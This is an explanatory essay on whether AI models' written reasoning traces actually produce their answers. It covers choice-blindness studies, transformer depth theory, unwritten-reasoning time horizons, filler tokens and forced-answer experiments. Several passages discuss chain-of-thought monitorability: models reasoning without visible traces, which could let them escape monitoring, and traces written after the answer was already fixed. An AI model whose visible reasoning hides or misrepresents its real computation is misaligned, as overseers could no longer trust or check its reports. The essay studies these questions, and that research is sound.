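Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, describe a case in which a witness's statement may have changed the memory it was supposed to record. A woman in Oregon survived a shooting at a campsite in 2003. In hospital, she could not pick the suspect out of a set of photographs, but she identified him as the gunman after the police asked her a series of leading questions. About five weeks later, she had forgotten that interview. The police asked her to review her answers, and she came to believe them. She testified at the trial that she "always knew it was him". Prosecutors won a conviction in 2005 and dropped the charges in 2014. Cochran and colleagues accept that nobody can know exactly what happened to a single witness.

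The same four researchers had tested the idea experimentally in *Memory Blindness* (Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus, 2016). Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a master's thesis, gives a detailed account of the first experiment, in which students watched a slideshow of a man stealing a woman's wallet. It had four further steps:

1. After about 15 minutes of questionnaires, the students answered ten questions about what they had seen, such as the thief's height, on 15-point scales.
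2. After another break, they saw their answers again. The software had moved three of the ten by four points, so a thief whom a student had described as 5 feet 10 inches tall might now be 6 feet.
3. For each answer they got a follow-up question, which made them engage with it.
4. After a last break, they answered the original ten questions again.

Cochran analysed the answers of 165 students. On the altered questions, their final answers moved about one point towards the false version, a quarter of the size of the alteration. Of the changes students made to these answers, 81.5% were towards the false version. Changes to the unaltered answers went equally often in both directions, as expected from ordinary forgetting.

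Half of the students believed they were reading another participant's answers. The alterations affected this group more on one measure, and the groups did not differ on the other. So people did adopt false versions of their own reports, but labeling the words as their own did not increase the effect.

In the second experiment, according to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?*, 379 participants watched a man steal a stereo from a car and picked him out of a line-up of six photographs. Later the researchers showed them their choice and asked how they had made it, but showed some of them a different face from the same line-up. Over half of these people did not notice. When all the participants saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the swap picked a different face from their original one, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. Most of the people who changed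 their choice picked the face that the researchers had falsely presented as their original choice.

The gap between 54% and 13% probably overstates the effect of noticing the swap. Someone with a hazy memory of the thief is more likely to miss the swap, and also more likely to choose differently the second time for unrelated reasons. People who saw a swapped face changed their choice significantly more often than people who did not, and this result is firmer because the researchers controlled who saw one.

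These witnesses gave ratings or chose photographs rather than drafting text, and they had finished their reports before anyone altered them. The experiments test whether a false record can displace a memory, not whether changing a paragraph would alter an argument the writer is still working out.

### How often people notice

Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness, and Cochran and colleagues review a range of studies that measured it:

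| What the researchers altered | How often people missed the change |
|---|---|
| Which of two faces the person found more attractive | 74% |
| Which of two jams a shopper preferred | about two-thirds |
| Ratings of the person's own psychological symptoms | over 60% |
| Answers to a survey on moral and political questions | over half |
| Which face the person picked after meeting someone in the street | over 40% |
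| Admissions of rule-breaking, such as shoplifting | about 15% |
| The same kind of admissions, reviewed a week later | 36% |

Some of these figures count people and others count individual alterations, so small differences between rows mean little, but the spread is still large. People seem to notice changes more often when the altered answer incriminates them and they gave the original answer recently.

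Detection is also hard to measure. Of the people in Trouche's first experiment who said they had noticed the trick, only 32% could identify which problem it involved. In the wallet experiment, 4% of students mentioned something related to the experiment's real purpose, but 36% showed some suspicion, counting everyone who found anything odd or guessed the purpose from a list of four.

People who miss an alteration may go on to defend it. In the moral and political survey, which Cochran also describes, the researchers reversed some of the statements people rated, so that a person who had opposed government surveillance of email now seemed to support it. When asked for reasons, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had given minutes earlier. In a study of symptom ratings, people who accepted inflated scores still rated those symptoms higher a week later.

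A person whose words are altered may notice the change and keep the original view or may adopt the new version, and the odds vary greatly with the task. A model that reaches its original answer despite an altered trace has behaved like most of the witnesses who noticed the swapped face, while one that follows the alteration has behaved like many of those who did not. Neither response alone shows that the model differs from a human writer. A researcher would have to compare how often people and models respond in each way on similar tasks, with similar edits at a similar point in the work.

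### Thinking aloud and explaining

All these experiments change the content of a person's words. Other studies test whether putting thoughts into words affects performance at all, by comparing people who speak while they work with people who work in silence.

What people are told to say matters. Suppose someone is solving a puzzle by moving discs between pegs. If they are told to think aloud, they voice whatever is already passing through their mind, perhaps "small one there, now the big one". If they are told to explain their moves instead, they have to give a reason for each one, and they may not have had a reason until the experimenter asked.

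*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down, but thinking aloud didn't bring the same benefit, so extra time is unlikely to be the whole reason explaining helped.

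There may be exceptions to the near-zero average, since some researchers report that talking makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles that require a sudden insight. The meta-analysis compared how well people performed, so it doesn't show how complete or accurate their spoken reports were.

With those limits, thinking aloud is a case where a person's words can reveal their thinking without affecting the result, because they would have had much the same thoughts in silence. Explaining is more like knowledge-transforming, because having to give a reason can make the person rethink the problem. It also makes their words a worse record of how they would have worked without being asked to explain. Both tasks involve speech and measure success on problems with a right answer, so the results apply more directly to a model working through a calculation than to a writer making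 up their mind.

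## What written steps add to a model's computation

A language model often does much worse when it must answer at once than when it can write first, whereas people solve problems about as well in silence as when they think aloud. The model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps between one token and the next, and it usually gets more by writing.

### Layers and serial steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes the results of the layer below, combines information from different places in the text and passes new results up. The number of layers, called the model's depth, is the same for every forward pass in a standard transformer, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a page of logic. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later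 layer. Depth therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass.

Writing out steps lets a model carry out a longer chain of calculations than the layers in a single pass allow. A result that has reached the last layer is output as a token, and the next pass takes that token as input at the first layer and can process it through every layer again. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer runs T + 1 passes, so its longest possible chain of calculations grows from L layers to L × (T + 1). For a model with 100 layers and a 500-token trace, the maximum rises from 100 layers to 50,100.

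Later passes can also read internal results from earlier passes directly, but only at a higher layer than the one that produced them. Only the written token returns to the first layer. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Following a ball through ten swaps

Suppose five cups sit in a row with a ball under cup 3, and someone swaps two of the cups, ten times in all. The question is where the ball ends up.

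| Swap | 1↔3 | 3↔5 | 1↔2 | 2↔4 | 4↔5 | 1↔4 | 3↔5 | 2↔3 | 1↔2 | 1↔4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now in place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each entry in the second row depends on the one before it. A small transformer with six layers that applies one swap per layer would get only as far as the sixth swap in a single pass, leaving the ball in place 5 when the right answer is 4. If it can write "5", the next pass can start from there and finish the last four swaps. It could also write all ten positions, using only one layer's worth of work for each. By this method, a model with L layers needs at least n/L passes, rounded up, for a chain of n steps, so a deeper model can write fewer intermediate positions.

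A model can also work out the result of the swaps without notes by merging them in pairs. One layer can turn ten swaps into five rearrangements, and the next layers can merge those into three, then two, then one. Six layers are therefore enough for up to 64 swaps. Some tasks have no known shortcut like this, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating with the result.

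### The main theoretical result

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

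"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" (Li et al., 2024) analyzes transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. It proves that without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, provided that the internal representation of each token grows slightly with input length. Roughly, the model can write down the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs as needed.

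Without written steps, a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class AC⁰. Tracking a ball under five cups through a list of swaps is outside AC⁰, so no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. A transformer can solve the problem if it writes a trace that grows in proportion to the list. If its precision can increase with the length of the input, the limit without written steps rises to TC⁰, a larger class that also allows majority-vote gates. The cup problem is widely conjectured to be outside TC⁰ too.

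A few written steps add little to what a transformer can compute. Li and colleagues showed that if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million), the transformers they studied can still solve only problems in AC⁰. Under somewhat different assumptions, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) leaves open the possibility that so few steps add some power, but shows that they would not be enough to work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, given standard conjectures.

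Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, which a network can do in parallel. A single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three were composing rearrangements (the cups problem), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit. On these, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed completely, while fairly shallow ones succeeded with written steps.

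These results show that some setting of a transformer's weights can solve a problem, but not that training will find it. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, while Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that real models have a large but fixed limit on how much text they can take in. And a model can fail at a task that its layers could in principle handle. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so we can learn something about GPT-4 from its collapse when its written working was corrupted, but little about transformers in general.

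A looped transformer can also get more serial steps without writing, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to work reviewed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looping can reproduce any deterministic computation that written steps make possible, using as many loops as there are written steps. The theory therefore shows that long chains of dependent steps need more than one pass through a fixed stack of layers, which a standard transformer can get only by producing text.

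### Notes on paper

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the reasoning trace to the working people jot down during a hard maths problem. Both store intermediate results.

A person working without paper doesn't have to stop after a set number of steps. They can follow a ball under shuffled cups for as long as their attention lasts, or think about one hard step for five minutes before writing anything. A standard transformer gets only one pass before it must produce a token. Paper also supplements a person's memory, so someone who loses their notes will still remember some of what they worked out, while a model whose trace is deleted starts again from the question.

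The shopkeeper in the earlier sections came to a new view of the bus lane by drafting a letter to the council. Someone who tracks a ball on paper has no view to revise, but couldn't get to the answer without writing down the steps. A trace can also be indispensable in this way without being much like knowledge-transforming.

### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure what a model can do without a chain of thought (no-CoT) by making it answer problems immediately. They often report the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, put GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon at 3.0 minutes. Based on models from 2019 to April 2026, it forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

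The forecast was too cautious. In September 2026, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports, researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks from the same collection. They instructed it to give its final answer as the very first token, and it used essentially no hidden reasoning. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, but the gains were uneven:

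| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

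Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, a task much like the ten swaps above. This is consistent with the theory, since ten lookups can easily fit within a large model's layers. But it shows that a model no longer necessarily has to write out ten dependent steps to complete them. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, which the researchers changed for Astra to bring out its unwritten reasoning. They doubt that this affected the comparison much, and a different prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 92%.

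It is harder to turn these scores into a single horizon. The method fits a curve to the model's accuracy, after correcting for lucky guesses:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, or the value of t at which accuracy is one half, and k measures how steeply accuracy falls as tasks get longer. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers has a horizon of 2.5 hours and is nearly flat, with k at only 0.276. Astra was close to perfect on many of the tasks, and few of them were long enough to show where it starts to fail.

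The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, whose tasks would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary, they got 9.2 minutes. They think the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that the curve fitted to the real data did not predict such failures, so the assumption needed other evidence. They replied that Astra already fails at many short puzzles, such as sudoku and KenKen, and would surely fail at much longer ones. That is reasonable, but the estimate still depends heavily on an assumption. The scores in the table are better evidence of progress than any of the horizons.

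*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports results from tests of models before release by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes under the same condition.

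The horizons of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 40 minutes for Astra are not directly comparable, so they don't show thirteenfold growth. AISI used only mathematics, while *Think Fast* mixes mathematics with puzzles, coding, language and other tasks. The human times also come from different groups of people. A problem that takes a strong competition student five minutes might take most adults an hour, so the same model performance would count as a longer horizon if the times were based on slower people. All these times are also estimates.

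Minutes also can't be converted into serial steps. Astra's horizon on individual benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. A person may spend most of those 2.6 hours reading, which a transformer does in parallel. Comparisons within one scale are safer, and on AISI's scale Astra's horizon was nearly seven times that of the best earlier model.

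### What raises no-CoT capability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) identifies lower perplexity in the base model and certain changes to the architecture as two causes of better unwritten reasoning. The base model is the model after training on large amounts of text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token of text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

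Lower perplexity plausibly goes with better unwritten reasoning because text is full of results without the working that led to them, such as a sum followed directly by its total. A model can predict the total well only by computing it within one pass, so training that rewards better prediction also rewards unwritten calculation. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower base perplexity do better without a reasoning trace. That evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity tend to be better at most things, but it suggests that developers will get more unwritten reasoning even if nobody aims for it.

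Architecture may have contributed to Astra's results. Hashim describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can run at most about twice as many dependent layers in a pass as a model from 2023, and most of the progress since then must have come from using the layers better.

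### Filler tokens

If a trace helps only because it carries intermediate results, meaningless text should not help. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not help their model.

By late 2025, filler text did help some models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when the problem was followed by a count to 300. Dots, dummy Latin text, and repeating the problem worked about as well as counting. Telling the model that the extra tokens were a distraction rather than room to work on the problem made no real difference, so the gain did not come from the wording of the instructions.

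For GPT-6 Astra the effect on competition mathematics was larger:

| Filler: counting up to | Change in accuracy (from 77.1%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 points |
| 50 | +6.5 points |
| 100 | +9.5 points |
| 500 | +12.4 points |
| 1,000 | +11.6 points |

In the same test, gains on most other tasks were small or zero. On a set of 106 strategic problems with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points.

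Filler gives a model more positions in the text at which it can compute in parallel. Many mathematics problems have parts that a model can compute separately and combine later, which may be why filler helps with them. Filler cannot lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The experimenter chooses it in advance, so it carries no result back to the first layer. A real trace also provides extra positions, so some of its benefit may not depend on what the words mean.

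Filler seems to provide only a small share of the benefit of reasoning for Opus 4.5. The model solved about 91% of the same competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, a gain of about 46 points. Filler accounted for 6 of those points, and the rest required text that the model wrote itself. It is less clear how much of the benefit filler could replace in newer models, since Astra gains more from it.

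### Necessary, useful and habitual traces

A trace is necessary if the model could not have found the answer without it except by a lucky guess. It is useful if it makes a right answer more likely. It is habitual if the model would have done just as well without it and writes it only because training has made it write before answering. The label depends on both the model and the problem. For example, writing out the steps of a four-digit multiplication is useful for GPT-5.2 but habitual for GPT-5.5, which hardly ever needs them.

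Comparing accuracy with and without traces is a simple way to sort them, but averages can mislead. Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 91% could mean that a trace improves its chances on every problem, or that the trace is habitual on the 45% of problems the model can already solve and necessary on the others it gets right. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times without a trace. If the model is right on some attempts and wrong on others, the trace is useful for that question. GPT-6 Astra's answers without a trace hardly varied, which suggests that, at least for Astra, many averages come from a mixture of necessary and habitual traces.

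If a model needed a trace to reach its answer, the trace can't have been post-hoc, because the model had no answer before writing it. This is the theory's strongest link to the question of whether a trace produced its answer. It applies to the trace as a whole, so individual lines may still be padding. The words also may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

When a model writes out reasoning steps by habit, we can't conclude whether they shaped its answer, because the answer may still depend on them even if the model could have reached it without them.

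## Cutting the trace short to find where the answer settles

To find where in a trace the model arrives at its answer, researchers stop the trace partway and make the model answer at once. Comparing the model's scores with and without a trace shows only whether the trace as a whole helped.

The usual procedure starts from a trace that the model has already finished:

1. Split the trace into sentences.
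2. Give the model the question and the first sentence, then close its reasoning and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the answer that the model gives and how probable it was.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, and once with no trace at all.

The model's reply after each cut is a forced answer. Lanham and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a similar one to produce their confidence curves. The experimenter removes text instead of rewriting it, so the model wrote everything left in the trace and has no foreign text to react to except the phrase added to force an answer.

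### Defining the commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to define the point at which an answer settles. Their step confidence, pᵢ, is the probability of the forced answer after i sentences. In practice they take the probability of the answer's first token, and they discard traces in which two different answers, such as 49 and 420, start with the same one. With no trace the confidence is p₀, and with the whole trace it is pₙ. They set a threshold halfway between the two:

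τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

Each step then falls into one of three stages:

- **No-guess:** confidence is at or below the threshold.
- **Mid-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, but the forced answer differs from the one the model gives after the whole trace.
- **Final-guess:** confidence is above the threshold and the forced answer matches the final one, whether or not it is correct.

The commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

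Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The trace and figures below are invented.

| Step | Sentence | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no trace) | 50 | .12 | | No-guess |
| 1 | I need the numbers that 2 or 5 divides. | 50 | .15 | +.03 | No-guess |
| 2 | Fifty are even and twenty are multiples of 5. | 70 | .61 | +.46 | Mid-guess |
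| 3 | But some numbers are in both groups. | 70 | .30 | −.31 | No-guess |
| 4 | Those are the ten multiples of 10, so I take 10 away from 70. | 60 | .92 | +.62 | Final-guess |
| 5 | Check: 1 to 10 has six such numbers, and ten times six is 60. | 60 | .94 | +.02 | Final-guess |
| 6 | The answer is 60. | 60 | .95 | +.01 | Final-guess |

The threshold is .12 + ½(.95 − .12) = .535. Step 2 is above the threshold but has a different answer, so it is a mid-guess. The boundary is step 4, where confidence rises by .62. The last two sentences together add only .03.

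### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), one set of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions.

In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (over 3,119 traces), compared with only about 1.3 times in the invented trace. The boundary usually came well before the end, often after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, so its position depended more on the model than on the task. Confidence then stayed above the threshold in all the traces. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without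 affecting it. That text often includes rechecking, which on their account doesn't change the answer.

On MATH-500, 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces contained at least one mid-guess instead of going straight to the final answer. The median trace length was 428 tokens with no mid-guess, 609 with one and 904 with more. Different traces of the same problem tended to have the same mid-guesses. Of all the mid-guesses in a pair of traces, a median of 71% appeared in both, so most reflect something about the problem rather than random wavering.

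Mid-guesses seem to be the closest thing in a trace to Kennedy's first vote, a conclusion that the writer held and then gave up. They show that the available answer changed during the trace, but not always that the model changed its mind. The 70 in the invented trace could be a mistake that the model goes on to correct, or it could be the sum so far, which the model would never have offered as its answer without the interruption. Gemma 4 often gave such partial results on AIME, such as 21 when its final answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

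### Corrupting numbers on either side of the boundary

If the answer forms at the boundary, errors before it should do more damage than errors after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by changing some of the numbers by 1 to 5 and forcing a new answer. In one condition, they gave the model only the text up to the boundary, with some numbers changed. In the other, they gave it the whole trace, with numbers changed only after the boundary.

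| Share of numbers changed | Original answer survives, changes before the boundary | Original answer survives, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The experiment's design accounts for part of this gap. When the errors came after the boundary, the model still had all the earlier working, which alone was enough to produce the answer, but when they came before it, the model had no undamaged copy of the working and no later text that might have corrected the errors. A fairer comparison would keep the whole trace in both conditions.

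The results in the right-hand column also suggest that "epiphenomenal" is the wrong word. The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, but changing half of the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs, which could not happen if the model ignored it.

Some of those changes may occur because the end of a trace often contains the answer, so changing numbers there can change the stated answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to take its answer from wherever the text states one, even if the steps lead to a different one. In the same paper, when the experimenters stopped the reasoning early, the answer was mostly unavailable at first and built up step by step. A model can therefore need the steps while it is writing them but make little use of them once the answer is written.

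### How sudden the change is

Finding a boundary is not evidence of a sudden change, because every trace has a largest rise, even one in which confidence climbs steadily. If the confidences were .10, .26, .40, .55, .72, .85 and .96, the largest rise would be .17 and the boundary would again be step 4, although nothing special happens there.

The evidence that confidence changes suddenly is the ratio of 4.6 and the clustering of confidences near the no-trace and full-trace levels, with few in between. Scalena and colleagues report both for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, so the other two models may behave differently. They also kept only traces in which confidence in the correct answer rose by at least .5 from start to finish, which removed the flattest curves.

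A sudden rise in confidence can also come from nearly finishing a calculation rather than from making a decision. A model that depends on its working to multiply 3,417 by 2,068 cannot give the total until it has all three partial products, so its confidence should jump when the last one appears. "Commitment" suggests choosing between options, which fits a multiple-choice question better than a calculation.

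*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) appears at first to show a more gradual process. The paper studies language drift, the tendency of traces to move away from ordinary language when training rewards only correct answers. Before comparing traces, the researchers checked that their models were not writing them post-hoc. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and compared the probability of the model's final answer at each cut with its probability after the full trace. If a trace is post-hoc, this probability should stay flat. In nearly all the models and training runs, the average probability kept rising towards the end of the trace. The exception was a group of Gemma models that the researchers had selected partway through training.

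However, a steady average can hide sudden changes in individual traces. Suppose a model's confidence in its answer jumps from zero to full in each of three traces, at 30%, 60% and 90% of their lengths. The average rises in stages across most of the trace even though each answer settled in a single step, so the two findings are compatible.

Sullivan and Koller also replaced each trace with one of similar length from another question. The original answer became less probable in every training run, so the models were using the content of the traces and not only the extra tokens. The average fall in probability was between .84 and .92 for Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning, but only .05 for one Gemma run. These were very small models working on grade-school word problems, and some got fewer than a quarter right even with a trace. Models this weak have little chance of reaching the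 answer before they write the trace, so the result is little evidence about whether stronger models write post-hoc traces.

### Traces whose answer never changes

The boundary study cannot show how many traces are post-hoc from the start, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model had answered correctly without reasoning. That was reasonable for finding out where reasoning helps, but it removed the traces most likely to be post-hoc. The 43% to 68% range for where the answer settles therefore applies only to questions on which the trace made a difference.

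Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept those traces. They forced an answer after every sentence and counted how often it was the same from beginning to end, including the answer with no trace:

| Task | Qwen3-4B: forced answer never changed | gpt-oss-20b (medium effort): forced answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool for a request | 97.7% | 93.0% |
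| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 88.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 50.3% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 19.4% | 8.0% |

The same model can therefore write mostly post-hoc traces for one kind of task and hardly any for another. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of queries, but that is an average over these tasks. A test with more mathematics and fewer tool choices would have given a much higher figure.

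An answer can stay the same even when the trace is not post-hoc. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so a blind guess would match the final answer a quarter of the time. A genuine check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a bill in their head and then confirms the total on paper ends with the same number, but would have changed it if the totals had differed. Forced answers alone cannot distinguish such a check from a trace that would never have changed the answer.

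Forced answers can also make an answer look as if it settled later than it did, because they flicker, and a single flicker near the end of a trace can look like a real change. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's forced answer changed almost 14 times per trace, but fewer than three times when Datta and colleagues counted only answers that held for several sentences in a row. Some apparent changes of answer are therefore noise. The same smoothing raised the share of mathematics traces whose answer never changed from 8.0% to 13.3%.

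In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on a larger set of 3,551 problems and also kept the questions that the model could answer immediately. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and counted the answer as settled from the first point after which every forced answer matched the final one. In 12% to 17% of traces, the answer settled only at the very end.

On the harder set of problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer was fixed, compared with 64% on the broader set. Half of all traces had a fixed answer within the first 36% of their length. Wrong answers often settled early too. In traces that finished with a wrong answer, 59% of the tokens came after the answer was fixed. Much of the text after an answer settles may be checking, but any checking in these traces failed to correct the error.

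### An available answer and a settled one

A model forced to answer partway through a trace might have given a different answer if it had been allowed to continue. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, write that forced answers "measure which answer is available, not when the model decided". They checked the method on completed traces, where forced answers matched the models' own answers in 98.3% to 100% of cases. This rules out a fault in the forcing phrase, but it cannot validate answers taken from the middle of a trace, where the model has not yet given an answer to compare them with.

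Lorup tried stopping each trace as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, by which point the answer had held for about 4,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the harder problems and by 2.4 on the others. The model would later have replaced many of those steady answers with better ones. An answer that looks settled may therefore be a long-lived intermediate guess, and the point where it really settled is visible only in the complete trace. Probes, which read a model's internal activations, are one way to look for that point while the model is still writing.

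Another method avoids forcing altogether. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), the experimenters let the model continue freely from a partial trace many times and count how often it reaches the original answer:

stability = (number of continuations that end in the original answer) / (number of continuations)

In the invented trace, a forced answer after step 2 gives 70. If the model continued freely from there 100 times and reached 60 in 95 of them, its final answer would be almost certain to be 60 even while the forced answer was still 70. The two measures can differ because forcing shows the answer the model gives when stopped, while free continuation shows the answer it is likely to reach. A model may also commit firmly to an answer when forced, then abandon it when allowed to continue. The paper reports that correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because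 models sometimes settled firmly on a wrong answer very early.

Someone reading a trace usually learns the answer later than an experimenter who cuts the trace short and forces one. Lorup searched each trace for the first explicit statement of an answer, such as "the answer is", that no later statement contradicted. Only 30% to 61% of traces had one before the end, and 5% to 11% of the tokens came after it.

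The same problem arises when a model chooses actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) covers 1,276 decisions about whether to move up, down, left or right. The experimenters made the model choose a move about every 20 tokens and defined commitment as the earliest point after which its preferred move never changed. They could identify a commitment in the wording of the trace for only 753 decisions, or 59%.

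### Stopping at a budget

Cutting every trace at the same number of tokens shows how much the model gains from writing more. Carlon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. If a trace finished before the limit, they kept the model's original answer.

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
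| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| No limit | 76.8% |

The model could get about two-thirds of its final score without writing any reasoning, and most of the remaining gain came within the first 2,048 tokens. The gain depended on the trace's content. Replacing the trace with one from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, more than replacing it with random tokens did.

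Early answers could also be hard to change. When Qwen's answer at the stopping point was wrong and the researchers let the model continue for a long time, it ended with the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases and kept the same wrong one in 35.8% to 55.8%. The early answer may have steered the later reasoning, but the questions Qwen gets wrong early are probably harder than average, and it might have got them wrong anyway.

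The length of a trace partly reflects how the model approaches the task. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues compared completed traces written at low or medium effort with high-effort traces cut to the same length. Answers from the completed traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, lower effort did better mostly because its traces had already finished. When both traces were unfinished, the differences were small and mixed.

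A forced answer from the middle of a long trace therefore shows how far that trace has got, not how soon the model could have answered if it had been trying to finish early. For example, Gemma 4 may reach its boundary earlier than gpt-oss-20b because it writes out a solution quickly and then spends a long time checking it, rather than because it needs less reasoning to find the answer.

Telling a model its token limit did not make it plan its work to fit, as a person with a deadline might. Qwen3-14B wrote traces 12% to 17% shorter when the prompt asked it to be concise and stated a token limit, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On graduate-level science questions, the median trace had about 3,740 tokens when the stated limit was 512 and 3,925 when it was 16,384. Asking the model to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro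 from 59.7% to 63.5%.

Training can shorten traces more effectively, and it offers a separate test of whether the later text matters. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. On 8,983 new problems, the trained model used about a third fewer tokens, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original. Where Lorup had measured the settling point, 86% of the removed reasoning had come after it. This result, obtained without interrupting the model, supports the idea that models can usually do without that text.

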